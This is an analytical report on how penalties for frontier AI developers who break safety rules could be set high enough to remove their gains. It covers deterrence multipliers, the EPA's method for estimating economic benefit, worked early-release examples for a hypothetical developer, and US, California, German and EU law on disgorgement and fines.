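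The best reply is to attach large multipliers only to specific duties. A court can tell fairly easily whether a developer finished an eight-week test, but it is much more likely to misjudge whether the developer took "reasonable care". Under SB 53, though, a developer facing a $1.6 billion penalty for breaking its own framework would have a strong reason to promise less in it or word it more vaguely. A legislature that wanted penalties of that size would probably have to specify the most important tests itself.

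### Making worse violations cost more

Someone who has decided to break the law may still choose between a smaller and a larger violation. Economists say that a penalty has marginal deterrence if it discourages the larger one. One of the survey's examples is a factory deciding how much of a pollutant to release into a river. If the penalty is the same for any amount, it gives a factory that releases some no reason to release less.

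A flat penalty can make a larger violation profitable when a smaller one is not. Suppose Halden gains $8 million for each week of testing it skips, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined $100 million, however many weeks it skips. The expected penalty is $25 million, so skipping one week would leave Halden $17 million worse off on average, while skipping five would leave it $15 million better off.

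A penalty tied to the gain avoids this problem, because it rises from $32 million for one week to $160 million for five. However, a penalty based only on gain ignores how dangerous a violation is. Skipping a test for biological weapons might save a developer as much time as skipping a test for offensive language, and the penalty would then be the same. A legislature could add a larger margin for more dangerous violations. Polinsky and Shavell also suggest investigating the worst offences more intensively, which raises the expected penalty without changing the fine. They warn that under a steep scale, penalties for lesser violations may have to be so low that they no longer deter.

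The same penalty may also deter some more serious violations, because these are usually easier to detect. If Halden's chance of punishment rose to one in two when it skipped five weeks, the flat $100 million penalty would deter that violation as well. For this reason, Craswell argues that a multiplier is almost never necessary to achieve the best level of deterrence. A company that behaves better reduces both the harm it might have to pay for and its chance of paying at all, and that can be enough incentive.

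His argument concerns penalties that encourage the right amount of care, so it is less useful when the aim is to stop a violation completely. For that, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from violations at every level of seriousness, including small ones that the state rarely finds.

### Legal limits on multipliers

American courts may refuse to enforce a penalty many times larger than the gain. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and judges have applied it even to disgorgement with no multiplier. In August 2025, a New York appeals court cancelled a $464.6 million disgorgement order against Donald Trump as unconstitutionally excessive, according to JURIST's *New York appeals court rejects $465M award in Trump civil fraud case* (2025). Two of the judges called the order an "excessive fine" but approved the other restrictions on his business (Fortune,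 2025). The case offers limited guidance for AI penalties because the five judges disagreed about the underlying fraud findings and their ruling left a path to a further appeal.

Another limit comes from cases on punitive damages, which a court awards to a victim on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should normally be less than ten times the victim's compensation. In 2007 it held that a court can't use them to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Both rules make it harder to use a multiplier, which charges the violators that the state catches for the violations it misses. Hylton objects that the size of an award, or its ratio to compensation, means nothing until a court considers its effect on incentives. He thinks the Supreme Court's approach can stop states from imposing the penalty that would deter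 best.

These cases concern awards to private victims, so they don't directly limit a civil penalty set by statute. Some statutes already contain multipliers. The federal racketeering law allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits of an offence, and American antitrust law lets victims recover three times their loss. A penalty of twice the gain would deter the $400 million violation only if the chance of detection were at least one in two, and a penalty of three times the gain only if it were at least one in three. If the chance were one in four, a developer that had to pay three times its gain when caught would still expect to come out $100 million ahead.

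If the law doesn't allow a penalty of four times the gain, the state has to catch more violators. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a firm audits people who might game its decisions. Because audits cost money, the firm prefers to do as few as possible and impose the harshest penalty available. When the harm to wrongly accused people is included, the best penalty for society can be lower than the maximum. In the paper's worked case, that penalty stays the same however much people could gain by cheating, and larger gains require more audits. For frontier AI, that would mean holding the multiplier at a level courts accept and spending more on inspection as the value of a head start grows.

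## How can the gain from a violation be measured?

Applying the condition F ≥ G/p requires a figure for G, the gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the most developed method for estimating it. Since 1978, the agency has based its penalties for air and water pollution on what the polluter gained. In 1984 it built a computer program called BEN, short for "benefit", to calculate this gain, which it still updates every year with new tax, inflation and interest rates, according to EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*.

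BEN compares what a company did with what it would have done if it had obeyed the rule on time. Suppose a factory installs a filter two years after the deadline. The price of the filter is a delayed cost, because the factory still pays it but keeps the money for two more years. The electricity and labour to run the filter during those two years are an avoided cost, because the factory never pays for them.

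The agency combines the two by discounting. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. The agency describes its method in a notice in the Federal Register (2005), the US government's official journal. Staff estimate the company's cash flows with and without the violation, allowing for inflation and tax. They discount both to the day the violation began and take the difference. Then they add a return for the time until the company pays the penalty.

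Let N be the after-tax cash flow in year t with the violation, L the cash flow with lawful conduct, and r the yearly discount rate. The gain on the first day is

G₀ = Σ (Nₜ − Lₜ) / (1 + r)^t

and if the company pays T years later, the amount to recover is

G₀ × (1 + r)^T.

In the agency's example, a company delays buying $10 million of equipment for one year. It pays tax at 40%, prices rise by 1.8% a year, and the discount rate r is 10%. Tax deductions reduce the real cost of the equipment to roughly $7 million. Waiting a year raises the price by 1.8%, but after discounting, the purchase is about 7.5% cheaper in present value. The gain is $519,767 as of the day the company should have bought the equipment, or $571,744 if it pays the penalty a year later.

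The EPA sets r at the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. Critics wanted the agency to use the much lower rate on short-term government debt, arguing that past savings carry no risk. At 2.6%, the penalty in the example would be $533,281. A company that discounts at its own rate of 10% would value that penalty at $484,801 on the first day, about $35,000 less than its gain, so it would still profit from delay. (The notice prints a difference of $48,480, which doesn't match its other figures.) The EPA kept the higher rate. The choice of rate matters more in slow cases, because over three years a gain grows by 33% at 10% but by only 8% at 2.6%.

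Training notes from NEWMOA (2022), an association of environmental regulators in the northeastern United States, list what a company could do with the money it saved, such as hire staff, advertise or invest in research. The discount rate already represents the return on such uses, so a regulator that also added the profits from the advertising would count the same gain twice.

### Why extra sales need a separate calculation

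The EPA designed BEN on the assumption that a company's revenue would have been the same with or without the violation, so staff can calculate the gain from costs alone. The assumption fails when the violation itself brings in sales. One of the agency's examples is selling the banned pesticide DDT on the black market, which no spending on pollution control could have made lawful.

The agency calls this kind of gain "illegal competitive advantage" and calculates it case by case, because it concluded that no single program could handle the range of situations. A company's books record its actual sales, but estimating what it would have sold without the violation requires inferences about customers and rivals.

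The agency asked a panel of economists to review its approach. *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory* (EPA Science Advisory Board, 2005) defines the gain as the amount by which the violation raised the company's profits or reduced its losses. It suggests that staff first ask whether the violation brought in sales that the company would not otherwise have made. If it didn't, BEN is enough. If it did, staff should ask whether the company could have made those sales lawfully at a higher cost. If so, the avoided cost may be a good approximation of the gain. If not, the gain includes the profit on those sales.

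An AI developer's gain can change by a factor of ten or more depending on whether it could have complied without delaying its launch. Suppose a company skips a required eight-week test that needs a finished model and can't be sped up. The company had no lawful way to make the early sales, so the profit on them is a gain. If it could instead have finished the test by its launch date by hiring a second team for $30 million, it could argue that its only gain was the $30 million it saved. A regulator should ask for evidence that this was a real option at the time, such as a price quote from the testers or a record of spare computing capacity.

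Avoided costs can also overstate the gain. Suppose a rule requires a developer to run a safety filter on every request, at one cent per request. Without the filter, the developer cuts its price and answers 10 billion requests instead of 8 billion. The avoided cost on 10 billion requests is $100 million. But with the filter, the developer would have chosen to answer only 8 billion, presumably because that was more profitable, so its true gain is between $80 million and $100 million. Skipping a one-off test doesn't create this problem, because the test costs the same however many people use the model. The panel warns that where a few large sellers dominate a market, as in frontier AI, avoided cost could overstate or understate the gain, depending on how the sellers respond to one another.

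The EPA counts the gain even if the company didn't know it was breaking the law, and even if the whole industry was breaking it too. If every frontier developer skipped the same test, they might not win customers from one another, but each would still have saved the cost of testing.

### What an AI developer can gain

Most of a frontier developer's gain probably falls in the category that BEN leaves out. Each component of the gain needs its own evidence and its own account of what the company would have done lawfully instead.

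| Component | Records that would prove it | Lawful alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tests and security | Test budgets, quotes from outside evaluators, time sheets, invoices for secure servers | Pay for the work when the rule or framework requires it |
| Earlier revenue | Daily billing for each model, launch plans, sales forecasts | Keep selling the older model until testing ends |
| Customers won and kept | Contract dates, sales staff's notes on rival offers, renewal rates | Win some of the same customers later and lose others to competitors |
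| Funding at a higher valuation | Investor presentations, written offers, board minutes | Raise the same sum later or at a lower valuation |
| Knowledge, data and successor models | Experiment logs, records of the data and earlier models behind each new model | Learn the same things later, or pay for lawful data |

The savings on testing are the easiest to calculate and often the least important. A company that skips a $20 million test avoids the full cost. If it runs the test eight weeks late instead, it saves only the return on the money for eight weeks, about $0.3 million at 10% a year. It may save a little more if the price of computing falls in the meantime, which staff can account for in BEN by entering different costs for on-time and late compliance.

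The gain from earlier revenue is harder to measure, because a head start can affect sales long after it ends. The Science Advisory Board's panel considers a company that starts operating six months before it is allowed to and needs a year to reach full sales. Its sales are higher than they would have been with a lawful start for 18 months, because a lawful start would not have brought it to full sales until then.

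The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a company releases a model eight weeks early, and its sales grow evenly over a year to a rate of $10 billion a year. The company brings in only about $0.12 billion during those eight weeks. But sales stay higher than they would have been after a lawful release for another year, and the total extra revenue comes to $1.54 billion, or eight weeks of sales at the full rate. This assumes that the company retires the model on the same date either way. If it also retires the model eight weeks earlier, with no gain for the successor, it gains only the return on having the money sooner.

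Some customers stay after competitors have caught up. Suppose the customers a company won by releasing early bring it a margin of $50 million in the first year, and a fifth of them leave each year. At a 10% discount rate, that margin is worth $50 million in the first year, $36 million in the second and $26 million in the third, or about $113 million over the three years. The regulator has to decide how many years to count. The panel thinks that estimates become more speculative the longer the supposed effect lasts, and that a claim of a permanent gain in market share would probably not survive scrutiny. The regulator could reasonably base the cut-off on renewal rates from the company's earlier launches. It also has to subtract any sales already included in the $1.54 billion lead.

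When a violation helps a company raise money from investors, the gain is the better price it gets for its shares. The money itself isn't a gain, because investors receive shares in return. Suppose a company raises $10 billion at a valuation of $250 billion, counting the new money, and so gives up 4% of its shares. If it had complied, it would have raised the same sum at $200 billion and given up 5%. The existing shareholders keep an extra 1%, worth $2 billion at the lower valuation. Their gain never appears as profit in the company's accounts. It also overlaps with the other components, because investors pay more for shares when they expect new customers to bring profits. A regulator that takes those profits should not take the whole $2 billion as well.

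A released model also produces conversations and error reports that can help the developer train the next one. The simplest measure of this gain is what the developer would have had to pay for equally useful data from a lawful source. If the data also let the developer release the next model earlier, the regulator could value the extra weeks like any other head start. The regulator can use logs to establish that engineers used the data, but not how much it improved the model. An expert might find out by training small models with and without the data and comparing them.

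### A model released eight weeks early

Suppose a company skips a $20 million test and starts selling a model eight weeks early. The model brings in $10 billion a year in revenue at a 50% gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, mainly computing. Half of the buyers would otherwise have used the company's older model during those eight weeks, at the same price and margin.

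| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue over eight weeks ($10 billion × 8/52) | $1.54 billion |
| Gross margin at 50% | $0.77 billion |
| Margin left after removing the half that the older model would have earned | $0.385 billion |
| Cost of the skipped test | $0.02 billion |
| Gain before tax | $0.405 billion |

The gain depends heavily on how many buyers would have used the older model. It is $0.79 billion if none would have and $0.17 billion if four-fifths would have. Billing records would show how many customers switched from the older model to the new one and what they paid before and after. If the older model would have earned only half as much from each of those customers, the gain rises to about $0.6 billion.

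The margin is also uncertain, at least for anyone outside the company. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts OpenAI's adjusted gross margin at 33% in 2025. A forum discussion, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than 70% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Both figures are secondhand, and they are for different companies. At 33%, the gain in the example would be $0.27 billion, and at 70% it would be $0.56 billion. A regulator with the power to demand internal accounts could narrow this range considerably.

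Tax and delay also change the figure. If the company pays tax at 25%, its gain after tax is about $0.3 billion. If it pays the penalty three years later and earns 10% a year on that gain in the meantime, the gain grows back to about $0.4 billion.

These methods all measure what the company actually gained, which may differ from what it expected. The panel gives the example of a company that illegally develops a wetland for a business that then loses money. Its realised gain is zero, but it broke the law because it expected a profit. Similarly, an AI developer might release a model early and find that few people want it. If the penalty only took away realised gains, that developer would pay nothing, and a successful developer would pay no more than it had gained.

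The panel couldn't agree on a general rule for when to use the expected gain. It suggested that the agency might estimate that gain from the business plan that executives or the board saw, or from the average profits of comparable ventures. For a developer, the equivalents would be the forecast that supported the early launch and the sales of its previous models. The panel also warned enforcement staff against simply choosing the measure that gives the larger penalty.

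### Which costs a developer can deduct

If the model in the example cost $2 billion to train, the company might deduct that sum and claim that it gained nothing from the early release. This deduction is wrong as a matter of economics, because the company would have spent the $2 billion even if it had waited. The training cost therefore does not affect the difference between the two sets of cash flows.

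The company might ask to deduct only a share of the training cost. If the model stays on sale for two years, eight weeks' share of the $2 billion is about $154 million. But the company would have spent that money anyway, so the same objection applies.

A cost is deductible from the gain if the violation caused it. Deductible costs include the computing needed to answer the extra requests, which is already subtracted in the gross margin. They also include commissions on the extra contracts, refunds to those customers, and emergency repairs that the company would have avoided by finishing the test. The salaries of permanent staff, office rent and research on the next model are not deductible, because the company would have paid for them anyway. Courts have their own rules on net profits, which don't always follow the economics.

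The gain also depends on what the skipped test would have shown. The calculation above assumes that the model would have passed and gone on sale eight weeks later. If it would have failed in a way that no one could fix, the company could never have released it lawfully, and the gain would include all of the model's extra margin until the company withdrew it. The EPA similarly calculates the gain for a factory that can comply only by closing as if it had closed on time. After a full year on sale, the model's extra margin would be about $2.5 billion, again assuming that half the buyers would have used the older model. A regulator may therefore need to have someone run the missing test before it can calculate the penalty.

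A developer that loses money overall can still gain from a violation. If it lost $5 billion in a year when it would have lost $5.4 billion by complying, it gained $0.4 billion. It is hard to tell from company-wide losses whether a particular model pays for itself. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example in which each model brings in twice its training cost, but the company spends ten times as much on the next one. A $100 million model brings in $200 million the following year, while the company is spending $1 billion on its successor. The company's reported loss grows from $100 million to $800 million and then to $8 billion.

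A developer can gain from a violation even if it sells at a loss. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that AI companies currently subsidise their prices to build a customer base, much as Amazon did, and will have to charge more later. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Can AI companies become profitable* that GPT-5 probably didn't recover its development costs in the four months before a newer model replaced it, but adds that an unprofitable model can still attract customers, help a company raise money and inform later models. If the early release brought in only subsidised customers, the margin during the eight weeks could be negative, and the gain would come from renewals, funding and knowledge.

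Measuring the gain from a violation is separate from assessing whether a loss-making company can afford the penalty. The EPA uses one program to calculate the gain and another, called ABEL, to assess a company's ability to pay. A regulator that combined the two assessments would record a small gain for any developer with little cash, even if the violation had been very profitable.

### Training that never reaches customers

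A developer that trains a model unlawfully and never sells it has no early sales to count. Its gain depends on whether it could have trained the model lawfully.

Suppose a rule requires secure servers for a training run, and a developer spends $1 billion training a model without them. Secure servers would have added $50 million to the cost and delayed the start by ten weeks. The developer's gain is the $50 million plus the value of having the results ten weeks early. The $1 billion is not part of the gain, because the developer would have spent it anyway. If the developer used the model to write software, time sheets and project plans could show how much staff time the model saved in those ten weeks. If the results went into a later product, launch plans could show whether that product came out sooner.

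If the law forbade the run altogether, the lawful alternative is no run. The $1 billion is then a cost of the violation, and an economist would subtract it from the benefits. A company that discarded the model might have lost money overall, but it presumably expected at least $1 billion in benefits when it approved the spending. The gain that a penalty has to outweigh is the amount the company expected above that $1 billion. The size of the training bill doesn't show this amount, but the board's business case might, if the board wrote one.

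The value of what the developer learned may be impossible to estimate with any confidence. The Science Advisory Board's panel points to US sentencing guidelines for companies, which base fines on the gain or the harm, whichever is larger, and let a court use one if the other is too hard to estimate. But for a forbidden training run, the expected harm may be just as uncertain as the gain, so a legislature might do better to set the penalty in advance, using a proxy.

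### Compute cost, turnover and valuation as proxies

A penalty can be based on a proxy for the gain that is easier to measure. Suppose the company in the early-release example has a total turnover of $20 billion, and its $2 billion training cost was all for computing. A penalty of 10% of compute cost, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, would be $200 million. A penalty of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. Neither penalty would change if the company had released the model only two weeks early, although its gain would then have been about $120 million instead of $400 million.

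| Proxy | How well it tracks the gain | How a developer could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | Poorly; it measures the size of the project | Leave out discarded runs, repeated calculations or the training of other models that the project relied on |
| Turnover | Poorly; it measures the size of the company | Move sales to a partner or delay recording them, though auditors check the accounts |
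| Change in valuation | Better in principle, because it includes expected profits, but other news affects it too | Time a funding round, or give investors favourable terms in return for a higher headline price |

Compute has a cost even if a model has no customers, but that cost is hard to calculate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies may not disclose, or even track, exactly how much computation they use in training. Distillation makes compute cost a still weaker measure of the gain, because a small model can acquire much of the ability of an expensive one.

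*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) shows how much a model's reported cost can depend on what is counted. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, excluding the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned. A penalty of 10% of the reported cost would have been under $600,000. The paper recommends counting all the computation in a project, including the training of such "teacher" models and the runs that engineers later discard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded runs and repeated calculations.

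Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and this alone can put a developer's declared compute well below what its chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A penalty based on the declared figure would be a third too low. The paper also describes how data centre operators could show that their chips have not carried out a large undeclared training run, by adding up the chips' declared and verified uses and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. A regulator could use the same accounts to check a developer's compute cost, but only after allowing for discrepancies such as repeated calculations.

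Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for threats to national security. Without this exemption, a developer that ran more safety tests would face a larger penalty for any later violation. A company could describe ordinary training as safety work, so Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report with a justification that auditors can check. They also recommend measuring cost and computation separately, because a developer could keep a single measure low by switching between human-written data, which is expensive but needs no computing power, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but needs a great deal.

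Their paper is about thresholds that decide which developers a law covers. Undercounting helps only developers near such a threshold, but it would help every developer if penalties were proportional to compute cost, so the accounting rules would have to be stricter. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed SB 1047's use of average market prices for computing as a way to avoid "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of keeping its books so that successful films show no profit. Market prices prevent a company from understating what it paid per hour of computing, but it could still understate how many hours it used.

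Turnover is harder to falsify and easier to find, so it works well as a cap on penalties, but it can overstate or understate the gain from a violation. If penalties were set in proportion to turnover, a large company with many products would pay far more than it gained from a minor breach, and a start-up with no sales would pay nothing for a breach that doubled its value.

A change in valuation could measure that start-up's gain, but private companies get a new valuation only when they raise money or sell shares. Axios reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were widely expected to go public, which would give each a daily share price. Suppose a company worth $500 billion rises by 3% on the day it releases a model, while similar companies rise by 1%. The extra 2% is worth $10 billion. But that figure reflects investors' view of the whole model, including what it will earn after the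 date when it could have been released lawfully. It also leaves out whatever investors already expected before the launch. The change in value is therefore more useful as a check on the other estimates than as a penalty base.

For a model on sale, its revenue during the violation is a better starting point than any of these proxies, because it rises with the length of the head start. However, the developer holds most of the evidence. The EPA publishes standard cost figures for some of its programmes, partly for use when a violator refuses to supply its own. A legislature could similarly presume that the gain is the full gross margin over the period ($0.77 billion in the example) plus the cost of the skipped test. The developer could then reduce the figure by proving from its billing records how many buyers would have stayed with the older model.

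## When can a court or regulator take the gains?

A regulator that has calculated a developer's gain still needs legal power to take it. A US federal court can order disgorgement only if Congress has authorized it, either by name or by giving the court a general power to grant "equitable" relief. Equitable remedies come from the English courts of equity, which sat without juries and could make a wrongdoer hand over profits. Fines and most damages are "legal" remedies, for which a defendant can usually demand a jury.

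Four Supreme Court decisions since 2017 set the limits on taking gains for the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Neither agency exists to enforce AI safety rules, so each would usually base a case against a developer on what the developer told investors or customers.

### Disgorgement for misleading investors

Suppose Halden, the invented company that released its model five weeks early, also falsely tells investors that it finished the test, and they pay more for its shares as a result. The SEC could sue for securities fraud, whether or not the shares trade on an exchange. Courts have ordered disgorgement in SEC cases since the 1970s, according to *Supreme Court Decides SEC May Obtain Disgorgement Without Showing Investor Loss*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC obtained orders for $10.8 billion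 in disgorgement and interest, though Cadigan and colleagues note that a large part came from one long-running case.

*Kokesh v. SEC* (2017) limited how far back the SEC can go when it seeks disgorgement. A trial court had ordered an investment adviser to give up $34.9 million that he had taken since 1995, and about $30 million of it related to conduct before 2004, according to Goodwin's *United States Supreme Court Limits SEC Disgorgement* (2017). The Supreme Court applied the five-year limit on penalties, so the SEC could recover only about $5 million. One reason was that disgorgement can leave a defendant worse off than before the violation, which the Court regarded as punishment (US Supreme Court, 2017).

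*Liu v. SEC* (2020) limited how much the SEC can recover through disgorgement. A couple had raised nearly $27 million for a cancer treatment centre and spent most of it on marketing and salaries. The Supreme Court held that disgorgement is equitable relief only if it doesn't exceed the defendant's net profits and is awarded for victims. Judges must therefore deduct legitimate business expenses.

For an AI developer, the deduction could be large. The economic method does not deduct training costs the company would have paid anyway, but courts in copyright cases have sometimes let infringers deduct a share of their overheads. In the earlier example of a model released eight weeks early, the gain before tax was $405 million, and eight weeks' share of the training cost was $154 million. A court that allowed the deduction would take only $251 million.

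Six months after *Liu*, Congress expressly authorized the SEC to seek disgorgement, according to the law firm Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*. Congress kept the five-year limit on seeking disgorgement for most violations but allowed ten years for those that require proof of a guilty state of mind, such as most securities fraud.

That new power was the background to *Sripetch v. SEC* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch took part in pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell it at the higher price. When the SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him, he argued that without proof of investor losses there were no victims to receive the money. The Court disagreed. Cadigan and colleagues explain that the test is whether the defendant profited by invading someone's legally protected interests. If Halden's investors bought shares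 on a false assurance and the shares later rose, the SEC could still seek Halden's gain.

The ruling is narrow. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues, in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, point out that the Court didn't decide whether the newer statute removes the requirement that the money go to victims or the rule limiting disgorgement to net profits. The Court also didn't decide whether the SEC can obtain disgorgement for a technical violation that invades nobody's protected interests, because Sripetch had conceded that his schemes invaded such interests.

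This last question matters for safety rules because a developer that skips a test without lying about it exposes the public to risk but may not have wronged any particular person in the sense that equity requires. If Congress gave an AI regulator the traditional form of disgorgement, Halden could argue that its early release had no victims and that it should keep the $40 million.

Congress could create a broader disgorgement power that doesn't require victims. But the further disgorgement moves from its equitable origins, the more it resembles a penalty, and the stronger a defendant's claim to a jury becomes. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in *Sripetch* that SEC disgorgement has already become a legal remedy. In 2024 the Court held that defendants can demand a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, so the agency can't impose those penalties through its own judges. If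 the same rule applied to disgorgement, the government could still obtain it, but might have to persuade a jury of what a developer would have sold had it waited eight weeks.

### What the FTC can take for a first offence

The FTC has less power than the SEC to take a first-time offender's profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a trial court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in 2021. The FTC had relied on a section of its statute that allows a "permanent injunction", and the Court held that this covers future conduct, not past profits, according to the official summary in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

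Halden's false claim that testing was complete would probably count as a deceptive practice. The FTC could go straight to court for an injunction, but to recover money it would normally have to win a final cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue for redress. It would also have to show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Redress is for injury to customers, so the FTC could recover $2 million for the hospital group that relied on the claim, but not the rest of Halden's $40 million.

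The FTC can seek civil penalties in three situations:

- a company violates a final FTC order against it;
- a company knowingly breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices;
- a company knowingly does something that the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else.

Halden's first false statement might fit none of these and so carry no FTC penalty. But if Halden were already under an order and repeated the claim to 1,000 customers, it could owe up to about $53 million. That figure uses the 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation and assumes the court would count each customer as a separate violation.

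A settlement can include terms that a court might not order. The law firm Locke Lord lists FTC cases in which companies had to delete models built from improperly obtained data.

### California's disgorgement power

California's attorney general had a similar gap in powers until 2024. The state's unfair-competition law allowed injunctions, restitution and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court would have had to count at least 16,000 violations for the penalties to match Halden's gain.

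Under the reasoning of *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), restitution can't reach what Halden earned from satisfied customers. In that case, a broker lost a commission of more than $30 million when its client lost a South Korean military contract to a competitor that had allegedly paid bribes. The California Supreme Court held that the broker couldn't use the unfair-competition law to claim the competitor's profits, because the money had never belonged to the broker.

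California Government Code section 12527.6 now lets a court award disgorgement in cases that the attorney general brings under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws. City and county prosecutors can bring cases under the same laws but can't seek disgorgement.

The main reason for the change was unpaid restitution. In 2016 a court ordered Corinthian Colleges, a chain of for-profit schools, to pay $820 million to students in California, but the company had gone bankrupt and the students didn't get the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Assemblymember Maienschein Announce Bill to Compensate Victims* (2023) gives this and other examples, and adds that New York and Arizona already allowed disgorgement. Under the new section, the money goes into a fund for victims of companies that can't pay what they owe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's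 analysis of the bill, *Unfair competition and false advertising* (2023), says disgorgement is also meant to deter illegal conduct by making it unprofitable. The committee knew of no opposition, and no Assembly member had voted against the bill.

This power suits AI safety cases better than the federal ones do. The unfair-competition law covers any business practice that another law forbids. If Halden broke its safety framework, it violated SB 53, and the attorney general could presumably treat that violation as unfair competition even if Halden had never lied. The unfair-competition law's remedies add to those in other state laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. A developer may therefore stand to lose more in California than SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation, although no court has decided the point.

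Because of the special fund, the state can also collect the money without finding anyone Halden wronged. Jury rights are less of an obstacle too, because the federal right to a civil jury doesn't bind state courts. In 2020 the California Supreme Court found no right to a jury in unfair-competition cases, even where the government seeks civil penalties. That decision came before the disgorgement power existed, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to disgorgement.

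But a California judge has a lot of discretion. Under the section, a court "may" award disgorgement and must take account of the civil penalties and restitution it orders, but there is no formula for doing so. Suppose Halden gained $40 million and the court orders it to pay $2 million in penalties and $2 million in restitution. If the judge subtracts both sums from the gain, disgorgement is $36 million and Halden pays $40 million in total. If the judge subtracts only the restitution, disgorgement is $38 million and the total is $42 million. Under the first approach, the penalty adds nothing to what Halden loses, so it has no deterrent effect of its own.

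The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking OpenAI's profits. His claim may show how California courts use this discretion.

### Fines that include the gain

A legislature can also base the fine on the gain, so that a court doesn't need a separate disgorgement order. A general federal sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571(d), allows a court to fine a convicted defendant up to twice the gross gain from the crime, or twice the gross loss to others if that is greater. Halden's maximum would be $80 million.

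The statute applies only to federal crimes. Violating a California safety framework isn't a federal crime, but lying to investors or customers to get their money can be. The FRONTIER Act would also make it a crime to willfully disobey an emergency order, and the doubling rule would then presumably apply. A developer that earned $400 million by ignoring such an order could face a criminal fine of $800 million, on top of the civil penalties.

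In practice the gain may be too hard to prove. A judge can't use the doubling rule if working out the gain would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. Since 2012, the Supreme Court has also required a jury to find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. A civil regulator can reasonably rely on an estimate that half of the buyers would otherwise have used an older model, but that estimate may not persuade a criminal jury.

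German law comes closest to solving the problem of caps. Under section 17 of the Administrative Offences Act, a fine should exceed the offender's economic benefit from the offence, and the authority may go above the statutory maximum to achieve this. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig used this approach to fine Volkswagen €1 billion over its diesel emissions. Of that, €5 million was punishment, the maximum for the offence, and €995 million took away the economic benefit.

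If SB 53 had a similar clause, a court could fine Halden $40 million to take away its gain and up to another $2 million as punishment. The clause wouldn't include a multiplier, though.

| What Halden pays when caught | Total | Lowest detection probability that removes the expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalties for two violations | $2 million | None is high enough |
| California disgorgement, reduced by penalties and restitution | $40 million | 100% |
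| The gain plus SB 53 penalties, through California disgorgement or a German-style fine | $42 million | 95% |
| Twice the gain, after a federal conviction | $80 million | 50% |

The EU's AI Act treats the gain differently depending on who broke the rules. Article 99 covers most companies that supply or use AI systems, for example in hiring or credit scoring, and lists financial benefits gained or losses avoided among the factors that authorities weigh when they set a fine. Article 101, which governs fines on suppliers of general-purpose models, does not list this factor, but it requires the European Commission to take account of the company's commitments, including those made under codes of practice.

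The Commission could still treat a profitable breach as a serious one. Its guidelines on competition fines already allow it to raise a fine above the company's gain where it can estimate the gain, and it could adopt a similar policy for AI. Any increase would have to stay within the cap, and 3% of turnover would exceed a gain of $40 million only if the company's turnover were above about $1.3 billion. The German clause wouldn't help with a smaller company, because only the Commission can impose fines under Article 101.

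### Proving that the violation caused the gain

The SEC's statute covers only enrichment that a person received "as a result of" a violation, and Campbell and colleagues expect defence lawyers to keep contesting whether the violation caused the enrichment. If Halden's violation is a false statement, the state has to show that Halden received the money because of that statement. The hospital group bought access because it believed Halden, but other customers may never have read the claim.

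When a company misleads investors with a false claim that raises its valuation, the gain goes to its existing shareholders, so the company could argue that it has nothing to give back.

SB 53 gives developers an unusually good argument that a violation did not cause their gains. A large developer may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Halden could claim that, had it not violated its framework, it would have shortened the required test from eight weeks to three and released the model on the same day. A court that believed this would find that the violation brought no extra sales. The state could respond with evidence of what Halden would have done, such as emails showing that its executives feared the reaction to a weaker framework. Developers could not make this argument if the statute fixed the length of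 the test.

Courts can make causation easier to prove by shifting part of the burden of proof to the defendant. In *SEC v. First City Financial* (1989), a company had secretly acquired more than 5% of Ashland Oil and kept buying shares after the deadline for disclosing its stake. The company objected that other events had also affected the share price. A federal appeals court held that the SEC needed only a reasonable approximation of the profits connected to the violation, and that the company then had to show why the figure was wrong. The court upheld an order requiring the company to give up about $2.7 million.

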